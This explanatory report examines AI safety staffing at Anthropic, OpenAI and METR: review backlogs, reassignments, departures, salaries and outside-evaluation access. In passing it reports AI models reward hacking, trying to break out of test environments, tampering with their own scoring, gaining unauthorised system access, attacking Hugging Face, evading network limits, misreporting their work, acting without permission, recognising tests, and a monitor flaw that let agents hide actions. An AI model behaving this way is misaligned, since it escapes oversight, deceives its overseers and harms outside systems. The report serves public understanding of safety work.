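The number of people in safety jobs is harder to establish than their salaries. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic Hires AI Safety Experts to Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2026), Anthropic was hiring 32 safety and security specialists in July 2026 to prevent misuse in areas such as nuclear weapons, explosives, cybercrime and fraud. These were openings, so the figure doesn't show how many such specialists the company already had.

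A count of safety staff would also depend on which jobs it included. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical employees, of whom 60 do alignment and interpretability research, 80 work on safeguards and evaluations, 100 work on computer security and 60 check the quality of training data. Safety staff make up 6% of technical employees if the lab counts only the researchers, 14% if it adds safeguards and evaluations, 24% if it also adds security and 30% if it also adds data quality. All four figures would be defensible, so outsiders would learn very little from one published without a definition.

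The share also doesn't measure how much there is to check. Twenty reviewers who can each check 50 training tasks a month can check 1,000 in total. If their lab starts producing 2,000 a month, half will go unchecked, even if every post is filled and nobody has left.

### A backlog of checks at Anthropic

Anthropic trains Claude on tasks in simulated settings called reinforcement learning environments. In spring 2026, it was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post it published on August 31. In some environments, a model can get a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Automated tools flagged such environments, but a person had to judge each flag.

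In April Anthropic paused all changes to its production model environments for about a month. Its quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the system, and the people who had made the environments tested and repaired their own work. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. Google similarly returned excess operations work to the developers who had caused it.

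Anthropic attributes the backlog to the pace of production and doesn't mention vacancies or resignations. It does report that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and that flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is making warnings harder to dismiss. It doesn't explain whether the reviewers were overworked, lacked the right skills or had tools that produced too many false alarms, and each of these problems would need a different remedy.

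### Moving 150 product engineers

At the same time, Anthropic reassigned staff to deal with a security problem. In early April its security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The company's new model, Claude Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Staff were also using autonomous agents on a scale that the existing monitoring wasn't designed for, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly.

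About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

By Anthropic's account, its secondment of 150 engineers began nearly five months before the August post that described it, and most of the teams had already finished by then. The timing is easy to get wrong because the post was about later events. On July 30, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, which covered the August post, reported that the company "is seconding" the engineers, as if the move were new.

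If each of the 150 engineers spent two to three months on the work, together they did 25 to 38 person-years of it. A permanent team of 32, the number of specialists Anthropic was seeking in July, would do about as much in a year. But the permanent team would do as much again the next year, and its members would have expertise that few product engineers have, in fields such as nuclear weapons.

A lab can reassign engineers to protective work without persuading anyone to apply, so reassignments reveal little about whether engineers want such jobs. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 150 volunteered or could have refused. The reassignment does show that the company had many engineers it considered able to do security, reliability and privacy work, so a shortage of skills did not make those jobs impossible to fill.

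Pausing new features probably made the move easier to accept. An engineer who spends three months on security while her colleagues launch products may fall behind them at the next promotion round, but she loses much less if most of them have stopped launching too. In the multitask model, this is equivalent to cutting the reward for the visible task while asking for more of the less visible one.

The criteria for returning may have had mixed effects. They gave each team a clear goal and kept managers from pulling people back early, as managers do with maintenance staff at companies in the capability trap. But they were also based on the assumption that everyone would return to product work. A team that wants its old job back has reason to meet the criteria quickly and little reason to look for problems they don't cover. Security also needs continual attention, so someone has to maintain the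 new defences after the product engineers leave.

Extra staff also can't fix a problem managers have overlooked. Anthropic admits that the spring effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The incidents it disclosed in July occurred in an outside organisation's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake.

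Anthropic does not say how many of the 150 stayed in their new jobs, how many researchers moved, or how managers judged the engineers' work in performance reviews. The company could find out whether the move harmed careers by comparing these engineers' promotions over the next two years with those of product engineers of the same rank who didn't move. It could also let people keep the new job if they wished and record how many did, which would show whether engineers avoid protective work once they have tried it.

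### Credit for preventing failures

The labs' ads for model-building jobs often name the products a team has helped create. In *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, OpenAI credits the team with its o1 and o3 models. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist- Personal AGI (Post Training)* offers work on models that reach millions of people, and Anthropic tells applicants that its reinforcement-learning teams have contributed to every Claude model. An applicant can easily imagine telling a future employer about such work.

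OpenAI's agent-safety team aims to make severe unintended outcomes less likely, which is harder to point to than a product. Safety teams can name some products of their own. For example, Anthropic's Safeguards Labs team promises to turn its ideas into working defences. These recruiting messages show what the labs expect applicants to find attractive. They don't show what promotion committees reward, and Anthropic's ads for both safety and model-building jobs list duties, qualifications and pay but not how people get promoted.

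Anthropic made some of its prevention work visible by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that its checks had identified as open to cheating, then testing the model in simulations. The model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attack other simulated systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own scoring and to give advice on building biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the cybersecurity simulations.

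The experiment probably overstates what the reviewers prevent in an ordinary training run, because the researchers chose environments they knew to be flawed, while a normal run would mix them with sound ones. Anthropic also ran the test itself and has an interest in showing that its checks work. Still, comparing the two models gives a manager much better evidence of the value of quality control than a clean record would. The comparison measures the whole system of checks, so it doesn't show which reviewers deserve the credit. To learn that, she could plant some of the 80 flawed environments among new ones and record who finds them.

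## OpenAI's safety teams and the post of head of preparedness

OpenAI offered up to $555,000 a year for a head of preparedness and announced a hire less than six weeks after its chief executive publicised the job. But since 2023 the company has repeatedly split up or reorganised the teams that study severe risks from its models. Several people who left those teams explained why in public, and their statements show whether they blamed pay, status, authority, resources or disagreement with the company. Their accounts and OpenAI's both need some caution, because people who leave want to justify their decisions and the company wants to protect its reputation.

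### The Superalignment team

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who already ran its alignment research. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the team aimed to solve the problem within four years, using 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date". AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes Leike calling this "not a small amount".

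Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never got that computing power. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without figures on what the team used, and the wording of the promise makes it harder to judge. "Secured to date" fixed the amount in July 2023, so it would not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing power by then. The team would get 200 units, or 50 a year if spread evenly over four years. If the whole company used 500 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team's share would fall from 10% in the first year to just over 1% in the fourth.

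OpenAI also promised the computing power for work on the problem, not for the team itself, and expected many other teams to contribute. It could therefore have counted those teams' experiments towards the 20%. This ambiguity may explain why the two sides disagreed about the promise, but a team that can't run its experiments has the same difficulty whichever reading is right.

Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever left, and Wired reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, which had existed for about ten months. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in The Verge's *OpenAI researcher resigns, claiming safety has taken ‘a backseat to shiny products’*. He also wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, the chief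 executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

Leike complained about resources and the company's direction. He soon joined Anthropic to lead similar research, so he had not tired of safety work. A higher salary would not have helped him much, because researchers can't buy enough processors with their own pay to test a method on a large model.

Safety researchers may not have been the only ones short of computing power. In early 2026, OpenAI's internal projects were struggling to compete with ChatGPT for computing power, and researchers questioned the future of long-term work at the company, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures*. If so, the Superalignment team's problem was partly that it did long-term research at a company with a very popular product,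 and a team doing long-term research on new capabilities might have had the same trouble.

### Departures after Superalignment

More people left over the following months. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Kokotajlo was not a neutral source, since he had called the race to build such systems reckless. There is also no comparable estimate for staff who build the models.

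Miles Brundage, senior adviser for AGI Readiness, left OpenAI in October 2024. His team studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence. He thought he could be "more effective externally", according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. He also objected to limits on what he could publish. OpenAI dissolved his team. Its economic research went to the new chief economist, but Brundage did not say what would happen to the other staff, Fortune (2024) reported.

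The biologists Stern studied seemed to accept lower salaries in return for research freedom. Similarly, an AI lab that offers a policy researcher high pay and an important title can still lose her if she can't publish what she thinks.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, then left too, citing his departure and the end of the team among her reasons. Her case shows how one exit can lead to another without a change in pay or status, since people often take a job partly for the colleagues.

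### The first heads of preparedness

OpenAI created its Preparedness team in 2023 to test whether new models could cause severe harm, for example by helping someone attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Its first head was Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT. Less than a year later, OpenAI moved him to work on AI reasoning, and other researchers in the team left soon after, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*.

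A later head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in spring 2025 to become an intern on an OpenAI team that applies AI to healthcare. He explained that he was "back to building" 11 years after he last contributed code, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

Two heads of a checking team moved to building jobs in the same lab, as the low-status explanation predicts, but their moves are weaker evidence for it than they first appear. OpenAI reassigned Madry, so his move is evidence of what the company wanted, not of what he preferred. Candela said he had been a manager since 2009 and had drifted away from hands-on work, and he might have felt the same after running a product team. He also volunteered to be an intern, so he was probably not looking for higher rank. Still, his new job was in an application of AI, even though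 OpenAI must have had hands-on safety work he could have done.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that Candela had helped prepare the next version of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for assessing severe risks, and would probably stay involved in some way. OpenAI had also put all governance of this work under its Safety Advisory Group, a committee chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, a long-serving employee. The company advertised for a new head of preparedness about eight months later. The delay is poor evidence of a shortage of candidates, because OpenAI may have thought for most of that time that the committee was enough.

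### The advertisement and the new head

Altman publicised the vacancy on December 27, 2025. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the job paid $555,000 plus shares, but *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) describes that figure as the top of the base pay range. The $555,000 was 25% more than the highest salary OpenAI later advertised for a researcher on frontier risks. Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately".

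The new head would lead the technical strategy behind the Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). They would also help guide "high-stakes launch decisions", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Calls for a Head of Preparedness at OpenAI*. Helping to guide these decisions doesn't necessarily include the power to stop a launch.

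On February 3, 2026, 38 days after publicising the vacancy, Altman announced that he had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. Scandinaro had worked there on AI safety for less than a year. Before that, he was a product manager at Google DeepMind, where he worked on artificial training data for Gemini. He had moved from a job close to model building into safety, the opposite direction from Madry and Candela. When he announced that he was joining OpenAI, he wrote about the risk of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and how little time remained to prevent it.

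Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role". Public praise from a chief executive raises a job's standing, at least for a while. But Altman could have said the same with 50 strong candidates or only one, and a single hire is weak evidence of how many people could do the job.

### Safety under the research leadership

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). By mid-August a spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety".

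Heidecke had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and became head of safety systems three years later, when Lilian Weng left to co-found a startup. Jain had also led safety teams before her promotion. These cases show that a safety career at OpenAI can lead to a senior post, but two are too few to show how often this happens.

Chen said the teams were merged because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often. Safety work therefore needed more coordination and had to inform decisions about models and products earlier. Interviews with responsible-AI staff at other companies partly support him, because reviews went better when they began early.

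But the arrangement also makes one executive responsible for both research progress and the people who check it. NASA had a similar problem before both Shuttle losses, when many safety staff reported to managers who had to launch on time. An OpenAI evaluator who wants to delay a model may now have a boss who is better informed but less independent.

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks before the reported disbanding, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The disbanding was reportedly part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) that the team still existed, with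 separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

Both accounts describe the same division of work by subject, but they differ on whether a central team remains. In the original article, published before OpenAI replied, Constantin wrote that nobody seemed to have lost a job but that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Lacking a central team could matter when risks combine, for example if a model uses hacking skills to get around the controls in a biology test.

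Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI and began working on the dangers of AI systems that improve themselves, according to *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an article by the Italian news agency Adnkronos about the Financial Times report. If that is right, he ran all of preparedness for about six months before taking on one part of it.

Adnkronos listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI dissolved early in 2026, and doubted that the changes were a coincidence. Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, became chief futurist and then resigned in early July, according to Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Agarwal also left that month, as did the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who had been in the job for less than a year.

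### What the salary and the turnover suggest together

The high salary and short tenures are consistent with a post that is easier to fill than to keep stable. OpenAI found a well-regarded candidate quickly, so low status did not make the job impossible to fill. But a high salary doesn't make the position last or give its holder more power over a launch. Part of the pay may also compensate for instability, if a candidate who expects a reorganisation asks for more money in advance.

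The turnover may have little to do with safety. OpenAI was preparing to go public, and its commercial leaders were changing jobs too. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, announced her exit after less than a year, and several other senior figures had left or moved. Some employees took the repeated reshuffles as a sign that the whole company was unstable. Showing that safety posts are less stable than others would require comparing how long OpenAI's safety and product leaders stay, including those whose exits never made the news.

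### The release that OpenAI dropped

OpenAI's evaluators seem to have changed a major decision in September 2026. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but dropped it because of concerns researchers raised during internal tests. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

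Jain told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the model was better at finishing difficult tasks and less likely to give up. OpenAI therefore had to weigh persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

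This is good evidence that evaluators at OpenAI have real influence. Because of their test results, the company took a more capable product off its release schedule shortly before its developer conference. Everyone at OpenAI could see why, which made the evaluators' work unusually visible and may improve the standing of evaluation more than a pay rise would.

The decision is weaker evidence of evaluators' formal authority. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. None of these reports explains who made the final decision, whether OpenAI set the pass mark before the tests or what would have happened if a product leader had objected. OpenAI's evaluators may have succeeded because senior managers happened to agree with them, whereas Google's site reliability engineers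 can invoke a rule that freezes releases.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to agree. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its own work, so the fault was a quality problem as well as a safety problem. The evaluators had clear evidence from comparing the model with an earlier one, which they would not have for a new kind of danger. Earlier that month OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, whose cyber capabilities it rated "critical", with restrictions on its use for hacking, but it stopped the later model altogether because of unreliable behaviour.

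The timing may have helped too, because OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack. On September 20 an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted staff after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, so monitoring as well as evaluation affected its decisions that month. Without these incidents, managers might have released GPT-6.1 Astra with a warning.

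One case also can't show how often managers follow evaluators' warnings. News outlets report cancelled releases but usually not the warnings that managers override. If managers followed only one warning in ten, outsiders would probably hear about that one and few of the other nine.

### A new overseer and three dismissals

OpenAI's safety oversight changed again that autumn, when Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, announced on September 9 that he was joining its nonprofit board and the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it acted well. Disagreement with a company's course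 can therefore attract people to a post as well as deter them, especially if the post oversees the company's managers.

A month later, three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, said that OpenAI had fired them. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, without giving details. He believed he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

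OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found breaches of its rules on sensitive information and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company did not publish details of the breach, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

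Applicants can't tell whether OpenAI acted properly either, and this uncertainty could hurt recruitment even if it did. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". A careful candidate who thinks there is even a 20% chance that she is right has to consider the risk of dismissal before taking the job. Few model builders face that risk, because their work seldom requires them to discuss the company's failures with outsiders.

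### Reasons the leavers gave

| Person | What happened | Reason the person gave | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | Resigned in 2024 | The company's priorities and a shortage of computing power | Disagreement and resources |
| Brundage | Resigned in 2024 | More effective outside; limits on publishing | Lack of independence |
| Campbell | Resigned after Brundage | The end of her team and his departure | Reorganisation |
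| Candela | Moved to a healthcare team in 2025 | Wanted to build again | Preference for building |
| Korbak | Fired in 2026 | Believes his safety warnings were the cause | Disagreement, though OpenAI denies it |

None of them blamed low pay or low status, and authority came up only indirectly. Leike did not ask for a veto over releases, but someone who can't get leaders to change their priorities or provide computing power has limited authority. Only Candela mentioned a wish to build, which he contrasted with management.

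The reasons for other departures are less clear. PYMNTS reported Chen's reasons for the reorganisation in which Heidecke left, but none from Heidecke himself. Weng could have moved to a startup for almost any reason, including a wish to run her own company.

People may also leave out less flattering reasons for resigning. A researcher who resigns over safety can write an open letter about it, but one who wanted more admiration or a bigger share award has good reason to keep quiet. The table would then overstate the role of disagreement and understate that of pay and status. It also covers only managers and researchers. An engineer who maintains OpenAI's monitoring software and moves to a product team because nobody notices her work probably won't make the news.

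## METR's search for evaluators and the people who apply for AI safety work

People who object to working for an AI lab, or who have resigned from one, can still check its models from outside. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is one of the best-known employers for this work. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most capable AI agents and publishes its findings. METR accepts no money from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models.

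In August 2026 METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised a lot of money. According to Business Standard, METR then had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Her difficulty suggests that low salaries and objections to the labs are not the only reasons evaluation jobs go unfilled, since METR offers high pay and is not an AI lab itself.

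### METR's money and staff

METR was still looking for funds in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), which estimated that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By mid-August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. If each employee costs $600,000 a year, including benefits and office space, that would pay for a staff of 35 for more than three years.

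METR's staff grew more slowly than its budget. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported 20 employees in March 2024, and The Indian Express's *How do you measure an AI boom?* described a 30-person organisation in April 2026. METR therefore added about five people a year for two years, then about five more in the four months to August. In late November it listed 25 technical and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff, so the total was probably at least as high as in August.

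METR seems to have hired faster once it had more money, though these are round numbers. Barnes complains that it can't hire fast enough. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of her interview, reports that she would ideally make the team many times larger. The headline means roughly "Can't hire people even at $500,000 a year", which goes further than Barnes did. She also had a good reason to stress the shortage, because talking about it in an interview advertises the jobs for free.

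METR's job ads also show that it is hiring and having difficulty. In March 2026 it merged several research vacancies into one general ad. A copy from that month, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, gave a salary range of $250,000–450,000. By June METR was offering $285,548–503,116, which was 14% more at the bottom and 12% more at the top. In August, its ad *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offered about the same.

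An employer might raise pay in this way because it can't find enough suitable people, or because it is matching a general rise in salaries. METR was also offering high pay when it was much smaller, advertising a job at $209,000–555,000 in May 2024.

### Why high salaries were not enough

Some of the skills METR wants are scarce. At the end of August it advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* to investigate incidents in which AI agents attack computer systems. Applicants must have investigated severe security incidents from start to finish, be able to trace an intrusion through cloud systems, and know how labs train and deploy their models. If one in ten experienced investigators knows enough about AI, and one in ten of those would leave their job for a nonprofit, METR can recruit from only 1% of experienced investigators.

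The investigator's salary range is $402,048–578,583, which starts 41% higher than the range for evaluators. Both jobs have the same employer and mission, so scarce skills explain the difference better than a sense of mission does. Seniority could also explain part of it, since METR requires the investigator to have led serious cases but sets no minimum number of years for evaluators.

METR's hiring standard also seems to be high. Its *Careers* page describes a process that can include a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioural interviews and about two days of trial work at the office. An older notice described an ideal trial of one to four weeks, which few people with a full-time job could have managed. The shorter trial makes applying easier, but METR's ads don't suggest that it has lowered its standard. Without the numbers of applicants and rejections, outsiders can't tell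 whether METR turns down many good people or sees very few.

METR also has to compete with labs that offer shares, which it can't do as a nonprofit. Its salary range for evaluators resembles those that Anthropic and OpenAI advertise for some safety jobs. But the lab evaluator in the earlier example, with a salary of $450,000 and shares worth $300,000 a year, would lose about $247,000 a year by moving to METR, even at its highest advertised salary for evaluators. She would lose more if she had to give up shares that the lab had promised but not yet delivered.

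This makes Barnes's distinction between talent and money less clear. METR could offer the evaluator $750,000 in cash, and it tells "very experienced and exceptional researchers" that it may pay much more than the stated range, but its current staff would probably ask for similar raises. Paying 35 people an extra $250,000 each would cost $8.75 million a year, more than half of what METR had wanted for its three main areas of work in 2026. So METR may have enough money to hire people at its present salaries, but not to outbid a lab for everyone it wants.

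A shortage of supervisors could also limit METR's growth. If METR expanded its technical staff from 25 to 75 in a year, each current employee would have to train two newcomers while continuing to test models. METR's experienced people were already busy, since it published eight evaluations, reviews and red-team exercises concerning Anthropic and OpenAI between March and early November 2026. Several of them may be away at a lab for weeks at a time, when they can't easily supervise anyone. MATS Research found that AI safety organisations generally were short of supervisors.

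Low status is the least convincing explanation for hiring difficulties at METR as a whole. Its chart of the length of tasks AI agents can complete is famous among AI researchers and investors, and labs compete for higher scores on it. Governments, companies and religious groups have asked METR for help, and its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026.

But METR's fame may not make every job there prestigious. In June it was hiring mainly for the group that maintains its evaluations and runs them on new models. METR told applicants that this work depended more on software engineering and carrying out research than on research science. Someone who repeats a famous measurement for the twentieth model probably gets much less credit than the colleague who invented it. The shortage may therefore be worst in the jobs most like quality assurance, though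 METR may equally have needed more people there just because labs were releasing models so often.

### Two researchers who left labs for METR

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026 to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition makes every frontier lab invest too little in safety. Benton thinks a lab could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. He hopes to change the labs' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible. He also wants labs to disclose more about their progress and report more of their incidents and near-misses.

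Benton doesn't mention pay, promotion or the standing of safety work at Anthropic. He says his argument isn't about one company, and he describes many former colleagues as terrified by the risks of what they are building. His reasons resemble the ones Barnes gave for leaving OpenAI in 2022. She told TIME that there should be a neutral organisation to develop evaluations, and that she expected to be more comfortable and effective pushing for safety from outside.

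Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR in 2026 and declined offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. His choice comes closer to Stern's comparison with biologists, because he had several offers at once. If the labs' offers included shares, Engels probably gave up a good deal of money, though how much depends on the terms of each offer. His choice would be stronger evidence against low status if the labs had offered him jobs building models rather than safety jobs.

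These moves show that METR can attract people from leading labs, but not how many others turned it down. Benton also moved from one checking job to another, so he wasn't choosing between checking and building.

Many more people share Benton's worries than work at METR. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter warning that AI might be advancing beyond human control, according to 金融界. If 1% of them moved to METR, its staff would grow by more than a third. Most signatories may lack the right skills or prefer to stay where they are. Some may think that someone less conscientious would replace them if they left, as Benton reports of people he knows.

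### Where METR's staff come from

If METR recruits people who would otherwise have done similar work elsewhere, it fills its own vacancies without reducing the overall shortage. Suppose METR and two other organisations each have 10 evaluators and need 15. If METR hires five people from the other two, it will be fully staffed, but the three organisations together will still be 15 people short.

Barnes has said in an online discussion that when hiring, she tries not to take people away from other good work. She doesn't think METR has greatly reduced the talent available for technical AI safety. A critic disagreed, saying that about half of the staff were recognisable as people who had been involved in AI safety for four to eight years. The critic named 14 of them, including Barnes and Painter, and thought they would probably have been working on a related project if METR hadn't existed.

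Both could be partly right. Some of the 14 had been looking for projects rather than working on one, and METR may have given them jobs that nobody else was offering. Long involvement in AI safety doesn't show that someone left a useful job to join METR. A better test would be to ask the recruits where they worked before, whether their old employers replaced them, and what other offers they had.

Benton's move involves the same trade-off, since Anthropic's safety team lost a researcher when METR gained one. The public may still be better off if METR can publish findings that a lab would have kept private.

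### The conditions of outside testing

Evaluators outside the labs depend on whatever access the labs give them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. Several testers often had to share a single connection to the model, and their use of it was limited.

A shorter test can miss rare behaviour. Suppose an evaluator can run a model through 150 test tasks a day, and the model does something dangerous in one run out of 500. In two weeks she can complete 2,100 runs and has a 99% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once (1 − 0.998^2,100). In three days she can complete only 450, and her chance falls to 59%. Hiring another evaluator wouldn't help much, because both would share the connection's limit.

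The tests are also getting harder to build and interpret. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his company had been asked to make a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. The new version would need unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000–100,000 each, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1–2 million. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that models were cheating more and learning to recognise when they were being tested. Evaluators then have to spend more time reading the records closely to find out whether a high score is genuine.

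Chan said evaluators get short deadlines and limited access because labs can choose whether to let outsiders test their unreleased models. Evaluators therefore have to stay on the labs' "good side". METR's independent funding doesn't solve this, since a lab can refuse access even if it doesn't fund METR. According to 金融界, a shortage of evaluators might force AI companies to slow their releases, but that seems doubtful as long as the companies can release a model without waiting for an outside test.

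Evaluators' access varies widely between projects. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, test its system for monitoring AI agents, on terms described in CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Anthropic's later agreement with METR, reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, gives evaluators more freedom.

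| | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One each from METR and Redwood | Six from METR |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Company hardware, office space and internal systems |
| Publication | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Findings on risks, incidents and company practices |
| Redactions | OpenAI could make them, and the evaluators could not disclose them independently | Anthropic can require narrow ones, and METR can question them publicly |

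Despite the restrictions, the evaluators at OpenAI found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting the safeguards in use, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

An evaluator with good access may still be unable to publish her best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details could help rivals speed up their own research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

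This makes recruiting harder. Research freedom mattered to Stern's biologists, and limits on publishing were one reason Brundage left OpenAI. A researcher who joins METR to inform the public may find that she can't explain how she reached her conclusion. She will also have less to show her next employer. Labs also worry that embedded evaluators could take their secrets to rivals. If a lab responds by restricting where evaluators can work next, the job will become even less attractive.

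Some critics think the work depends too much on the labs to be called independent. In *METR DFIR Role*, a commentary on METR's ad for an investigator, security blogger Ottenheimer (2026) points to METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR worked on OpenAI's premises with data that OpenAI had assembled, and used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI had donated. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure and tone, and METR's researchers made changes in response.

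METR disclosed the arrangement in its own report, which is Ottenheimer's source for these facts. An investigator who cares about independence may be reassured by the disclosure and still not want the job. A higher salary would not address her objection, but a legal right of access to a lab's records would.

### Researchers are easier to find than managers and operations staff

AI safety has its own status ranking. Research attracts more people than the management and operations work that supports it, as Abbott's thesis about professional prestige would predict. MATS Research found a shortage of supervisors, which fits this pattern. Chris Clay argued in 2025 that AI safety training favours researchers, which would add to the imbalance by preparing more people for jobs that are already popular.

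Newcomers have many ways to learn research. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), one person's list of ways into the field, covers funded programmes for people outside the usual academic and lab routes. Most require neither a doctorate nor machine learning publications. Application periods are short, and many programmes for the coming winter had closed by October. Even so, a capable graduate can find a route into safety research much more easily than METR can find someone who has investigated a major cyber attack and understands AI agents.

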